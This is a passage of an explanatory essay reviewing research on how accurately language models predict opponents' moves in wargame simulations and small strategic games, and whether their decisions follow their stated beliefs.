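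Claude's predictions were off by an average of 85 points, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. GPT-5.2 underestimated its rivals' aggression by 43 points on average, and Gemini overestimated it by 55. Payne counts a prediction as exact if it falls within 50 points, and 66% of Claude's did. That standard is generous for ordinary warfare, because a prediction of a border raid (50) counts as exact even if the rival launches all-out conventional war (100).

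The worst errors came when a rival changed its behaviour. In one game, GPT-5.2 had often acted less aggressively than it had threatened to. As the deadline approached, Gemini predicted a conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign, which the simulation's random-accident rule escalated to full nuclear war. GPT-5.2's past behaviour was no longer a reliable basis for prediction, just as a correction fitted on old questions can fail on new ones.

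Payne's study can't measure calibration because its models gave broad confidence levels instead of probabilities. No published crisis simulation appears to score a model's probabilities for its rival's moves.

A much simpler game does allow such a score. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) had models play repeated hide-and-seek, with two hiding places, against algorithms that learned from the models' moves. The researchers therefore knew the exact probability of each opponent's next move. When OpenAI's GPT-5.4 predicted these probabilities from the history of play, its mean squared error was 0.064, a typical error of about 25 percentage points. Always answering 50% scored between 0.052 and 0.059 on other sets of matches in the same study, so GPT-5.4 probably did no better than a constant 50% forecast.

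GPT-5.4 did much better when the researchers told it what the opponent expected it to do. On 54 decisions, its error fell from 0.043 to 0.015, and it chose the best available option 96% of the time, up from 67%. The model could use correct information about its opponent's beliefs but had trouble inferring those beliefs from the opponent's behaviour. Outside a simulation, an agent has to infer them, and its rival may have reasons to mislead it.

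Accurate beliefs also help an agent only if it acts on them. Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, tested three models of 12 to 14 billion parameters on five small games with hidden information, such as simplified poker. At each turn, they asked a model to choose a move and, separately, to give probabilities for what the opponent was hiding. The models would have had to move an average of 25% to 29% of their probability to other possibilities to match the correct probabilities, which assume a near-perfect opponent.

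The researchers then checked whether each move was the best one given the model's stated beliefs. In the games where a model's moves responded to the situation at all, two models made such moves 17 and 19 percentage points more often than chance, and the third did no better than chance. Barkan and colleagues found much closer agreement between stated probabilities and decisions, but their models only had to accept or decline a contract.
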